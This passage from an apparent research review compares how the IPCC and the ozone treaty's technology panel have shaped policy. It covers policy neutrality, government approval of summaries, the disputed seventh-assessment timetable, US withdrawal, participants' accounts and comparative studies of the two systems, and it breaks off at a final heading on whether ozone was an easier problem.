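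Working Group III's 2022 report addresses some of this. It has separate chapters on energy, buildings, transport, industry and land, and the industry chapter covers steel, cement and chemicals separately. Its summary compares dozens of options by cost and potential, which is far more concrete than anything in the 1990 summary. Yet the report is nearly 3,000 pages long, and most of its 278 authors still came from universities, research institutes and government bodies. Governments still negotiated the summary, in a session that overran by two days.

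Parson's claim that these reports give policymakers no useful guidance now looks too strong. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that the sixth assessment was a "critical element" in the first global stocktake, the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. IPCC authors attended its workshops and disputed governments' unsupported claims. Hare singled out Working Group III's finding that cutting emissions was relatively cheap.

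That finding supported the case for more ambition but didn't specify which measure governments should adopt. When the stocktake ended in Dubai, the parties called for one specific measure, tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. The International Energy Agency and the International Renewable Energy Agency had already promoted that target. Both work closely with energy ministries, and together they may play part of the role that TEAP plays in the ozone treaty.

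Events since 2002 support Parson's argument on HFCs. In the Kigali Amendment, the ozone treaty's parties brought HFCs under the treaty and adopted a binding schedule, with TEAP assessing the substitutes. Solar power fits the argument less well. Its unit costs fell by 85 per cent between 2010 and 2019, according to the 2022 summary, and it had no ozone-style panel. Subsidies and mass production seem to have done what Parson hoped expert groups would do elsewhere, so such groups are at most one route to cheaper substitutes.

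### What neutrality protects and what governments remove

Defenders of policy neutrality think it keeps governments committed. If the experts recommended a carbon tax, a government that opposed the tax would have a reason to reject the whole report. If they stick to findings, they can get every government to approve the summary, which makes it hard for delegates to dispute the science in treaty talks. Critics reply that neutrality does more harm than good, because delegates use the demand for it to remove the options and comparisons that decision makers need.

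The critics' best evidence is the approval of Working Group III's summary in Berlin in April 2014. The draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed where emissions were growing. Some governments feared that these groups would be used to assign obligations in the talks leading up to Paris, and the approved summary left the figures out. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who all worked on the report as authors, explained in *Science* that year how political the choice of country groups can be.

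The section on international cooperation fared worse. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the underlying chapter, wrote in an open letter that governments removed almost three quarters of the text before they would accept it, including most of the explanations and examples. The removed material covered the agreements that the governments were trying to improve. It remained in the full report, which far fewer people read.

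The Berlin session may have been unusually bad. In 2016, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of several IPCC summaries and found that government review and approval generally made them longer. Many of the changes added explanation. Word counts can't show whether the most useful words survived, but they are evidence against treating approval as mainly a process of deletion.

Neutrality and government approval are separate things, though both sides of this argument tend to treat them as one. The figures removed in Berlin contained no recommendations. They were removed because any government could hold up the summary until they were gone. The IPCC could in principle stay neutral, as TEAP does, without letting governments edit its text.

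It would then lose the governments' endorsement, though that endorsement is easy to overrate. The four governments that resisted the 1.5°C report in Katowice belonged to the panel that had approved its summary two months earlier. Still, governments adopted the report's central numbers by consensus in Glasgow three years later, and they might have resisted more if they had not already accepted those numbers.

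### Maps of alternative policies

Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired Working Group III at the Berlin session, has proposed a way to discuss policy without prescribing it. In *Cartography of Pathways* (2015), he and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch suggest that assessors act as mapmakers and leave the navigation to policymakers. They reject the usual division of labour, in which politicians choose a goal and experts find the cheapest means, because people can't judge a goal properly until they know what reaching it would involve. A government might support a strict temperature limit, then discover that the cheapest way to meet it takes farmland for energy crops and raises food prices. It might then reconsider either the crops or the limit.

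Under their proposal, assessors would work with the people affected to set out several complete paths, including the costs and side effects of each. Governments and the public would debate these paths and perhaps revise their goals. Assessors would later check what the chosen policies had done and update the paths.

The 1.5°C report came close to this with four illustrative pathways.

| Pathway | CO2 emissions in 2030, compared with 2010 | CO2 captured from bioenergy and stored by 2100 |
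|---|---|---|
| Low energy demand | −58% | None |
| Broad shift to sustainable consumption | −47% | 151 billion tonnes |
| Continuation of historical patterns | −41% | 414 billion tonnes |
| High energy use, with a large temporary overshoot | +4% | 1,191 billion tonnes |

The pathway in the last row delays early cuts and relies on later capture equal to about 28 years of global emissions at the 2018 rate. A delegate who read the table would see that the 2030 figure depends on how much future carbon removal one is willing to count on. The governments in Glasgow adopted the single figure of 45 per cent without mentioning this choice.

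Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study the politics of climate science, doubt that such maps can be neutral. In *The IPCC and the Politics of Anticipation* (2017), they argue that pathways help make some futures seem normal. Their example is burning energy crops and capturing the CO2. Modellers relied heavily on this technology when it barely existed at scale, which made strict targets look feasible and the technology look like an established part of climate policy.

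Mapmakers could include pathways without the disputed technology, as the first row does. That only partly answers the objection, because someone still has to choose which pathways to model. Governments would presumably also have to approve the map, and in Berlin they removed material much less pointed than a comparison of rival policies.

### The dispute over the seventh cycle

The IPCC's seventh and current cycle began in July 2023, and governments still haven't agreed when its three main reports will appear. Carbon Brief calculated that in earlier cycles governments took between seven months and just under two years to agree on the timing. The dispute is over whether all three reports should appear before the second global stocktake ends at a climate summit in November 2028. Some governments want that, while others want the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to come later.

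Delegates narrowed seven proposals to four at the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
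| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Even under the fast options, Working Group III's report would arrive after the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, and at best two months before the final summit. Matti Goldberg, a former official at the climate convention, told Carbon Brief that some governments would then say they had too little time to consider such a big report.

Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted the 2028 deadline, according to Basu (2026) in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. They argue that overlapping reviews burden small government teams, and that researchers in poorer countries need more time to publish work the IPCC can cite. Saudi Arabia adds that the IPCC has a wider purpose than serving the stocktake. Supporters of the deadline, including many developed countries, the small island states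 and the group of least developed countries, think reports that miss the stocktake would lose much of their relevance.

Governments are in effect trading salience against legitimacy, and some are probably also stalling. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, sees both "obstruction" and legitimate concerns about inclusion. The position of the least developed countries suggests that poorer countries don't all want a slower schedule. But the concern about participation is well founded. The IPCC resumed the session online in December after more than 30 African countries had warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections. According to Carbon Brief's December *Q&A* (2026), a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part.

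The timetable dispute has also affected the IPCC's budget. The IPCC had been spending more than it received, and some countries opposed budget proposals that they thought favoured one schedule. The Addis Ababa session reached no agreement on the timetable or the budget, leaving what Carbon Brief's October *Q&A* (2026) called a "serious funding crisis". In early December governments agreed a partial budget for 2027, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, described as a "severe compromise", and postponed the timetable decision again, to a session in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs Working Group I, said the IPCC could continue its work only "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

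Skea warned in April that the reports could meet the 2028 deadline only if governments settled the dates by the end of 2026. By that standard, the reports will probably miss the deadline, although authors are still drafting them. If they are late, governments will have other sources, such as the UN's yearly reports on the gap between pledges and targets, but will lack findings that every IPCC member has accepted. Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*, gives the example of findings on how far some warming might be reversible.

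The length of the dispute suggests that both sides expect the reports to matter in the stocktake. The ozone panels largely avoid such disputes because their treaty fixes the timing of the review.

### The United States and the IPCC

The US has decided to leave the IPCC. Reuters reported in February 2025 that the government had stopped its officials from taking part in the seventh assessment, and they missed that month's session in Hangzhou. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to withdraw from the IPCC and the climate convention as soon as possible. The order, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), forbids membership, participation and other support. It lists the IPCC among non-UN organisations, although two UN agencies founded it.

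The US administration called the 66 bodies on its withdrawal list "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful", according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). The IPCC's policy neutrality evidently did not keep this government committed, but it may still help to keep others in, since no other country has followed the US out of the IPCC.

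American scientists can take part in the IPCC's seventh assessment without their government. A group of US academic institutions hosted by the American Geophysical Union (AGU) has handled nominations of experts, as AGU's *Call for Experts for Upcoming IPCC Work* explains. These institutions can supply authors but cannot approve a summary for the US, so a later administration could treat the assessment as a text its country never accepted.

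## What participants and users report

Researchers who have asked about the ozone and climate assessments have mostly spoken to the scientists who wrote them. These scientists generally trusted the science but complained about the workload, and some thought their own findings were too cautious. People in developing countries more often complained that the process was unfair to them.

### Inside the ozone assessments

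The historian Keynyn Brysse interviewed several scientists who had worked on ozone assessments. One of these interviews, *Neil Harris* (2009), is especially useful because Harris, a Cambridge chemist, had also worked on two IPCC reports.

Harris thought that policymakers paid most attention to the last chapter of an ozone science assessment, which shows how different emission cuts would affect chlorine in the atmosphere, and that the earlier chapters were needed to convince them that the last one was right. Policymakers would then adjust the options to what was politically feasible. On this account, the options made the report salient, and the science behind them made it credible. But this is a scientist's impression, and delegates might describe their own reading differently.

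Harris supported the ban on recommending policy. He thought scientists should be blunt about the consequences of inaction but leave the choice between a five-year and a ten-year phase-out to people who knew industry and government from the inside.

He also described how scientists on an assessment tested each other's evidence. In the late 1980s, NASA's scientists came to a meeting on ozone trends believing their satellite data were probably right. An expert on the ground instruments explained in great detail how he had kept them accurate since the 1960s, and nobody could find a mistake. NASA then checked its satellite more carefully and found that a part had degraded. Harris thought this kind of questioning made assessments more rigorous than ordinary journal review, where two reviewers read a paper and can't question its author directly.

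Harris thought that by 2009 the ozone assessments were becoming more like the IPCC's, with stricter review and tighter rules on unpublished work. A major report had included his own analysis of ozone trends before he published it, which the later rules would have prevented. He worried that the more demanding process would discourage university scientists, who got little time or credit for the work, and leave more of it to government laboratory staff. He thought the IPCC had gone much further in this direction.

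Even so, he attributed the slower action on climate change less to the IPCC's procedures than to the much larger number of emission sources and to opposition from industry. He thought industry had learned more from the ozone treaty about delaying regulation than scientists had learned about achieving it. Because he had worked in both systems, his view is modest evidence that the nature of the problem and the opposition to regulation mattered more than the design of the panels.

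The main study of TEAP's members is *Ozone Connections* (2002), by the sociologists Penelope Canan and Nancy Reichman. They examined the networks around the panel and attributed much of its effectiveness to the trust and personal ties that members built by working together. Their findings add a social explanation to Parson's account of what companies gained from taking part. They help explain how engineers from competing firms could agree on a report, but are weaker evidence of how government delegates judged it.

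### What the IPCC's authors and governments said

In September 2009, the IPCC surveyed its focal points, the officials who handle its business in each government, about participation in its work. It received 38 replies, from about a fifth of its members (IPCC 2009). Eighteen replies came from developing countries, 16 from developed countries and four from economies in transition. Governments had only nine days to answer, which may explain why many did not.

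A larger exercise followed in 2010, after errors in its fourth assessment had damaged the IPCC's reputation. The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The Council sent a questionnaire to government representatives, leading authors, critics and other organisations, and posted it online for anyone to answer. According to the Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), more than 400 people gave written or oral input. Since people chose whether to respond, their answers show the range of opinion better than they show how common each opinion was.

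The review committee judged the process "successful overall". It also found that even scientists and officials who took part often understood it poorly, and that the IPCC had no clear criteria for choosing its leaders and authors. The lack of criteria could hurt legitimacy even if the IPCC chose well, because people who were passed over couldn't tell why.

The InterAcademy Council's *Responses to the IAC Questionnaire* shows how far authors and users could differ over what the reports were for. One experienced author insisted that the reports be about science and not "policy questions". A government focal point, answering in Spanish, wanted policymakers to put forward questions in less scientific language, and asked for shorter summaries that gave the cost of proposed measures. A report that satisfied the author could easily have had little salience for the official.

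Authors also disagreed about government approval. One called it painful and inefficient, and thought it had made the summary vaguer. Another had been through it twice and said the chairs had kept "government mischief to a minimum", so the main conclusions survived. A third thought governments' involvement gave the whole effort legitimacy.

During the sixth assessment, the IPCC let a team of researchers observe its author meetings for the first time. In *Inside the IPCC* (2024), O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues drew on twelve of these meetings and more than 200 interviews over five years. They concluded that line-by-line approval sometimes makes the text less clear but gives it an authority that helps international climate action. Most of their interviewees were authors and IPCC staff, so the study offers more evidence about how people produce that authority than about how ministers respond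 to it.

### Do assessors understate risk?

In *Discerning Experts* (2019), Oppenheimer, Oreskes, Brysse and colleagues used interviews and historical records to study assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They concluded that assessors tend to understate how severe a threat is and how fast it may develop.

Scientists lean towards less dramatic estimates partly to protect their credibility. They expect critics to call them alarmists if they predict a disaster that doesn't happen, but think they may lose little if events turn out worse than they predicted.

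The wish to present a unanimous view can have the same effect. Suppose nine authors expect the sea to rise by 30 to 60 centimetres and a tenth thinks two metres is possible. All ten may accept the lower range as plausible, but only one will sign a statement about two metres. If the group publishes only what everyone accepts, readers won't learn about the most dangerous possibility.

The IPCC's estimates of sea level rise were also easy to misread. Its 2001 report gave a range of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100, whereas its 2007 report gave 18 to 59 centimetres for the end of the century. The 2007 range left out possible rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets because the authors thought they knew too little to estimate them. The summary explained this, but a reader who missed the explanation could have concluded that the danger had shrunk. The IPCC handled the uncertainty better in 2021, when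 it gave a likely range and added that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 with very high emissions.

One lead author who answered the 2010 questionnaire also thought that the IPCC's conclusions understated the risks and that sceptics received too much attention. But the IPCC can't have been consistently too cautious, because the review committee found that Working Group II's 2007 summary expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them. Critics also said the summary emphasised the harmful effects of climate change.

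The ozone record is mixed too. In the newsletter *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, Pielke, a political scientist who often criticises climate assessments, notes that the US National Academy of Sciences' estimates of long-term ozone loss fell from 11–16 per cent in 1979 to 2–4 per cent in 1983. Two years later, British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. The academy had not been estimating loss over Antarctica, so the hole didn't directly refute its figures, but it showed that the models had missed important chemistry.

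That mistake seems to have come more from ignorance than from fear of looking alarmist. The missing reactions take place on the surfaces of cloud particles. Harris recalled that such reactions were hard to study in a laboratory, and thought many atmospheric chemists had barely known about the polar clouds. Earlier studies of ozone records had also averaged over the year and given more weight to summer, when measurements vary less, which hid losses that were largest in winter.

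If a technology panel, out of caution, underestimates what industry can do, as TEAP's predecessor did in 1989, strong action looks harder than it is, even if the science panel has described the danger accurately.

### Readers in richer and poorer countries

Because the IPCC's original task included response strategies, some developing countries feared that Western scientists would dominate it and dictate the terms of climate policy, according to Pearce and Mahony (2023). In 1990 governments set up a separate committee to negotiate the climate convention, and the IPCC moved back towards scientific assessment and promised policy neutrality. The IPCC's distance from the treaty talks, which limits its direct influence, was therefore partly a response to developing countries' early doubts about its legitimacy.

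In 1995, a chapter by economists in Working Group III provoked a dispute between richer and poorer countries. To estimate the damage from climate change, the economists had put a value on deaths, based largely on what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. People in poor countries can pay less, so some estimates valued a death in a rich country about fifteen times as highly as one in a poor country. Many economists considered this method standard, but delegates from developing countries found it unjust. Governments approved a summary stating there was no consensus on how to value lives, but the calculations stayed in the chapter.

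*Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?* (1999), by the political scientist Frank Biermann, found that the IPCC had only a limited effect in India. He blamed the low priority of global environmental problems there, the lack of independent Indian research on them, and the small number of experts from developing countries in the assessments. He thought a continuing process such as the IPCC could adapt to such criticism better than a one-off assessment.

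Biermann's *Science as Power in International Environmental Negotiations* (2000) also covered ozone and biodiversity. He found that many experts from developing countries rejected the idea that assessments expressed a worldwide scientific consensus. Biermann thought many parts were unbiased, but in some cases assessors had left out information, framed a problem or chosen methods in ways that put developing countries at a disadvantage. He argued that even a few such cases could make governments suspicious of international science in general.

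India later had a concrete reason for suspicion, because the IPCC's 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In 2009 the Indian environment ministry published a paper by an Indian glaciologist that questioned claims of unusually rapid retreat, and the IPCC's chair dismissed it. The IPCC admitted its error in January 2010. India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, then said the country couldn't depend on the IPCC alone and promoted a national network of climate researchers. India was building the research capacity that Biermann had found lacking, partly because its government no longer fully trusted the international reports.

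That distrust later eased. Firstpost reported that the Indian government welcomed the IPCC's 2022 report on impacts because it reflected India's own calls for justice and equity. An official's praise doesn't show whether the process had become fairer or the government simply liked the findings.

The IPCC has tried to involve more people from developing countries. Each chapter of the sixth assessment had at least one coordinating lead author from the Global South, and a trust fund helped pay for travel. O'Reilly and colleagues found that being included didn't guarantee authors an equal say. Some had to argue in their second or third language. Some universities in the US and Europe reduced teaching loads for their IPCC authors, while many authors elsewhere did the work on top of their usual duties.

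Author numbers also remain unequal across regions. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that 42 per cent of authors in several recent IPCC reports came from Europe and less than a third from Africa, Asia and Latin America combined, although those three regions have more than three quarters of the world's population. In the African Arguments interview *We’re not quite there yet* (2024), the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said the organisation couldn't steer the world's research and could only address representation in its own work.

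The IPCC's reliance on research in English is another old complaint. The focal point who answered in Spanish in 2010 wanted the IPCC to use more research in other languages. More than a decade later, an IPCC vice-chair from Nepal told Dialogue Earth that the assessments had still considered only literature in English, and that the IPCC had not worked out how to change this. If a country's main studies aren't available in English, its officials may see gaps in the report that the authors don't know about.

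IIED (2026), a research institute, interviewed nine authors from the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, about what helped assessments engage with Indigenous knowledge. The most important factor was IPBES's formal recognition of Indigenous, local and scientific knowledge as equally valid. The IPCC has progressed only gradually. Nine interviews can't show how most authors feel, but they suggest that adding authors from more places won't help much if the rules still exclude their knowledge.

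The ozone treaty's fund gave its parties a way to answer such complaints. The IPCC has no similar means, because it can pay for authors' flights but not for a country's new power stations.

### The limits of asking participants

Harris was recalling events from about twenty years earlier and said several times that he couldn't remember the details. The archive that holds the interview warns that people remember the same events differently, and that later experience can change a memory. By 2009 the Montreal Protocol was a famous success, which may have made its early assessments seem more effective than they did at the time.

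Participants may also give their own work too much credit or overstate its neutrality. Clark and colleagues noted in 2006 that practitioners had learned a great deal about running assessments, but independent analysts had evaluated few of their lessons. *Science Advice and Global Environmental Governance*, an interview-based study of treaty science committees, argues that the committees' legitimacy depends partly on the story that they merely convey research findings. Members therefore have a reason to tell an interviewer that they kept politics out, even if they dealt with it every day.

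The biggest gap in the evidence concerns users. Few researchers have put the same questions to people who used both TEAP's and the IPCC's reports, so there is little direct evidence that governments found one more salient, credible or legitimate than the other. The negotiators of the 2016 Kigali Amendment would be good people to ask, because they relied on TEAP for advice about substitutes for HFCs and on the IPCC for figures on how strongly each HFC warms the climate.

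## Comparative studies, and whether ozone was an easier problem

Few people have rated both sets of reports, so the next best evidence comes from studies that compare several assessments, in which TEAP does very well. But another ozone panel with the same legal standing had almost no visible influence. When TEAP and the IPCC wrote a report together, faster cuts followed under the ozone treaty, while the parties to the climate convention did little more than express thanks. The panels' design therefore seems to explain only part of the difference.

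### Eight assessments side by side

In 2004 the programme that coordinated US climate research asked the National Academies what it could learn from past assessments. The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) compared eight of them. Its committee of twelve read the scholarship, heard from people who had run or used assessments, and drew on its members' own experience.

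The chapter *Diversity of Assessments and Their Potential Contributions* sorts assessments by their main question. A "process" assessment explains how the natural system works, an "impact" assessment describes the harm, and a "response" assessment sets out what people can do about it. A fourth type tries to integrate the other three. The ozone panels and the IPCC's working groups are both divided roughly along the lines of the first three types.

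| Type | Committee's verdict on the ozone panel | Committee's verdict on the IPCC working group |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Decisive influence early on, but each later report added less | The most developed of the three groups; showed effectively that climate change matters |
| Impact | No evidence of influence on policy debates | Reached an international audience but gave too little regional detail |
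| Response | Unprecedented success in technical advice, though industry experts later became harder to recruit | Important contributions, in a field with fewer proven models to follow |

Under both treaties, the science group did well and the impact group did worse. The committee's explanation is that natural scientists already agree on how to settle disputes about evidence, while people who assess harm need knowledge of particular places and have to make value judgements when they weigh losses to different groups. The ozone system is clearly ahead only in the last row.

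The committee reviewed the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel's products and found "no evidence that the substance of these products ever mattered" in policy debates. That panel had the same legal basis, parties and four-year cycle as the other two, so a formal link to a treaty can't be enough to give experts influence. One likely reason the panel had so little influence is that governments already accepted that more ultraviolet light would cause more skin cancer. They were still arguing about how much ozone would disappear and whether industry could manage without CFCs, and the other panels answered those questions.

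These verdicts are weaker evidence than they look. The National Academies committee conceded in its introduction that it is virtually impossible to separate an assessment's effect on decisions from economic and political influences. It therefore used salience, credibility and legitimacy as signs that an assessment was likely to be effective, so its study can't test whether those qualities lead to influence.

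### The committee's advice and its exceptions

The committee listed 11 elements of an effective assessment, beginning with a clear mandate and realistic goals. Others include enough money, a timetable that suits decision makers, honest treatment of uncertainty and independent review. It also suggested that established assessments could publish short updates, because repeating a full review every few years takes a lot of scientists' time.

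The National Research Council's own cases include exceptions to its advice on mandates. A US law required the National Assessment of Climate Change, which held 20 regional workshops and involved about 2,000 people, but according to the Council it had limited impact on American policy. The most influential ozone assessment in the study, a 1985 review, came out before the Montreal Protocol and its panels existed. Hundreds of scientists worked on the review, and its sponsors included WMO, UNEP and three US agencies. They wrote mainly for other scientists and included no executive summary, yet the committee called the review essential to breaking ten years of deadlock.

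That review was closer in form to the IPCC's Working Group I than to TEAP. It suggests that a long scientific report can influence governments without the ozone panels' procedures, at least when the main obstacle is disagreement about the science.

TEAP is also an awkward exception to the advice on review. The committee called it the "single area of conspicuous success" in involving experts, yet its early working groups met confidentially and nobody peer-reviewed their reports. The organisers relied instead on the rivalry between members that Parson described. The National Research Council recommended TEAP as a model for technology assessment, which it treated as a special kind of response assessment.

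The committee had doubts about how well that model would apply to other problems. In *Major Challenges to Achieving an Effective Assessment Process*, it reasoned that a new refrigerant or a new way of making foam affects only the industries involved, so convincing the people who work with the technology may be enough. Replacing coal with nuclear power could affect everyone, and the public might expect a say. TEAP's early engineers could also ignore costs and judge only what was technically possible, but the committee warned that experts on other problems can't assume innovation will make every option cheap.

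Another of the eight cases comes close to comparing the two problems under the same panel. A commission of the German parliament, made up of politicians and scientists, assessed both ozone depletion and climate change. The committee praised the commission's support from politicians, though party disagreements and the politicians' lack of expertise sometimes got in the way. In 1990 the German government set a target of cutting CO2 by at least 25 per cent by 2005, and in 1991 it banned CFCs. The same kind of advice was followed by a goal for climate and a rule for ozone, which is also how the results of the IPCC and TEAP differ.

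### The Social Learning Group

An earlier and larger comparison, the Social Learning Group's *Learning to Manage Global Environmental Risks*, followed ozone depletion, climate change and acid rain in nine countries and several international organisations from 1957 to 1992. The study, by thirty-seven scholars, divided risk management into separate tasks, such as assessing the danger, assessing the options, setting goals and carrying out policies. Harvard's Global Environmental Assessment project later built on it.

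The chapter *Option Assessment in the Management of Global Environmental Risks* (Clark, van Eijndhoven, Dickson and others, 2001) covers something close to what the 2007 committee called response assessment. Treating options as a separate task matters for comparing TEAP with the IPCC, because a group can describe a danger well without having studied possible responses.

The 2007 committee also drew on the group's work to argue that an assessment made early in a debate may be able to do little more than put the problem on the agenda, because nobody has yet defined the decisions that governments might take. Working Group III wrote its first report at roughly that stage, so it would have struggled to be as specific as the ozone technology panel even with the same members and rules.

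Following several problems through the same country holds national institutions and habits roughly constant, which is an advantage over comparing two international panels. But the study ends in 1992, so it includes the London amendments and the first IPCC report and almost none of either system's later record.

### One report for two treaties

By the late 1990s the ozone and climate treaties conflicted over HFCs. Companies were replacing CFCs with HFCs to comply with the Montreal Protocol, while the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 counted HFCs among the greenhouse gases that developed countries had to limit. Developing countries feared having to pay for new technology twice.

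The parties to the climate convention, meeting in New Delhi in October 2002, invited the IPCC and TEAP to write one integrated report by early 2005. A month later the ozone treaty's parties asked TEAP to take part. The IPCC's *Proposals for Special Reports, Methodology Reports and Technical Papers* (2003) explains that the report was wanted before the next full climate assessment in 2007 because developing countries were then choosing their replacements for CFCs.

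Three co-chairs from the IPCC and three from TEAP steered the work. The authors came from both communities, but the IPCC's rules governed the most important steps. The leaders of Working Groups I and III approved the authors, and governments had to approve the Summary for Policymakers. Even the part that TEAP coordinated, on future supplies of the chemicals, was "subject to IPCC procedures" under the terms in the UNFCCC's *Relationship between efforts to protect the stratospheric ozone layer* (2003).

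The contents looked much more like TEAP's work. IPCC/TEAP's *Safeguarding the Ozone Layer and the Global Climate System* (2005) has separate chapters on refrigeration, building air conditioning, vehicle air conditioning, medical aerosols and fire protection. Under the report's plan, authors were to describe each alternative's performance, safety, energy use, cost and availability in different regions. The report focused on options, and the parties to both treaties had requested it by decision.

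The climate convention did little with the IPCC's special report. The UNFCCC's *Special report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2005) contains draft conclusions for the convention's scientific committee. They praised the IPCC report's quality, encouraged governments to use it in their national strategies and invited them to submit their views. A year later, the committee's draft took note of those views and, according to the UNFCCC, suggested that governments use a workshop planned for December 2007 to exchange information on managing or reducing HFCs.

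The ozone treaty's parties asked for more work almost at once. TEAP had written a supplement on what the findings meant for the ozone layer, and in 2005 the parties adopted *Decision XVII/19*, which called for an expert workshop to list practical measures and their costs. They also asked TEAP to help find out why emissions estimated from equipment and sales didn't match atmospheric measurements. In 2006, in *Decision XVIII/12*, they asked TEAP to assess the listed measures, with a focus on HCFCs, the milder ozone-depleting substitutes for CFCs.

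TEAP's answer covered the benefits of ending HCFC use earlier. In September 2007 the parties adopted a faster schedule in *Decision XIX/6*. Developing countries would freeze their use in 2013 instead of 2016, and the main phase-out dates would come about ten years earlier, in 2020 for developed countries and 2030 for developing ones. At the same meeting, in *Decision XIX/8*, the parties thanked TEAP for its analysis of HCFCs.

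This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two systems. The parties to the two treaties were mostly the same countries, and they received the same text from the same authors, so differences in authorship or review can't explain why one group of governments went further. The case is also evidence against the idea that government approval makes a report useless for decisions, since a report written under IPCC rules started the process that led to the 2007 schedule.

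Unlike the parties to the climate convention, the ozone parties could change the deadlines for cutting a named chemical and had a panel ready to answer follow-up questions. The climate treaties let each country choose which gases to cut, so their parties had no obvious decision to take about HFCs. They also saw HFCs as a small part of a problem dominated by carbon dioxide.

That last difference is one reason the experiment is imperfect. The subject suited the ozone treaty, which already controlled HCFCs. The parties also had other reasons to act in 2007. The latest ozone science assessment had put the return of chlorine to its 1980 level 10 to 15 years later than previously projected. There were also worries that Kyoto Protocol payments to factories that destroyed HFC-23 might encourage them to make more HCFC-22, a refrigerant whose production creates HFC-23. The United States and several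 other countries proposed faster phase-out schedules themselves.

The joint report was largely about HFCs. The parties to the ozone treaty took eleven years to agree to control them, in the 2016 Kigali Amendment, even though TEAP was available throughout.

### The case that ozone was easier

A simpler explanation is that ozone was an easier problem and the panels mattered little. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, the chemicals were a minor part of the cost of a refrigerator or a circuit board, and substitutes turned out to be possible. Doing nothing would have caused enormous harm, much of it skin cancer in rich countries that could easily afford to prevent it.

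*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) made this argument about the United States. Its ozone estimates came from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which expected the Montreal Protocol to prevent more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. For Kyoto, it used estimates from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Action | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Benefit per dollar spent |
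|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | About $170 |
| The same ozone controls by the US alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion | About $65 |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion | About 4 cents |

The ozone figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars, but the ratios are so far apart that this hardly matters. The middle row is the most important because countries often avoid paying to protect the atmosphere in the hope that others will do it for them. On these figures, the US would have gained from cutting CFCs even if nobody else had joined.

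Any panel advising a government with those incentives would probably have looked effective. The American estimates predate the ozone panels' first reports, so the panels can't have created them. The largest chemical producers also had the profit motive that Gareau described.

American diplomacy then won support from other countries. Richard Benedick, who led the US negotiators, describes in *Contrasting Approaches* (1999) a campaign to weaken the influence of British and French chemical companies over the European position. The State Department quietly cultivated Belgium, Denmark and Germany. It also sent American environmentalists to encourage their British counterparts to raise embarrassing questions in Parliament, which led to a formal protest from the British government.

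*Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) summarises Sunstein's argument, noting that the US led on ozone but generally opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain was reluctant on ozone but supported limits for climate. A country's general attitude to science or the environment can't easily explain both positions. In 2007 the US administration that had rejected the Kyoto Protocol was proposing a faster phase-out of HCFCs, which again suggests that the costs of each problem mattered more than how the experts were organised.

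The sociologist Reiner Grundmann also questioned the importance of scientific advice. In *Ozone and Climate* (2006), he argued that governments agreed on ambitious ozone controls while the science was still uncertain, whereas a much larger scientific consensus on climate produced only modest agreements. If he is right, consensus is neither necessary nor sufficient for strong action, and political leadership deserves more of the credit. On this view, the IPCC's founders put too much faith in consensus.

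### Weaknesses in that case

*Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a post on the legal blog Volokh Conspiracy, objected that governments don't always follow a country's overall costs and benefits. A small industry with a lot to lose may lobby harder than millions of people who each stand to gain a little. American growers won years of exemptions for methyl bromide, which fits this objection.

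Magraw (2008), a lawyer who led an environmental law centre, thought Sunstein had understated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how many more kinds of response it needs. This criticism strengthens the broader case that ozone was an easier problem.

The Kyoto figures also cover only one treaty, which required no emissions cuts from developing countries in its first period, so they don't show the value of a better climate agreement. The huge estimated benefit of protecting the ozone layer depended on earlier scientific assessments. Without an estimate of how much ozone CFCs would destroy, the Environmental Protection Agency could not have estimated how many cancers would be prevented. National interest and scientific advice were therefore not entirely separate causes, although this is stronger evidence for the influence of the assessments before 1987 than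 for that of the later panels.

Grundmann's argument depends on what counts as consensus. Benedick agrees that nobody had proved, during the negotiations, that CFCs had already depleted the ozone layer. Scientists advised the diplomats not to rely on the Antarctic hole, because it might have had another cause. But Benedick thought the protocol would have been impossible without scientists, who had used models to give a credible warning of future loss. Governments acted on a serious assessment of the risk before they had proof, but waited for firmer evidence before agreeing to a complete phase-out.

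### Was ozone easy at the time?

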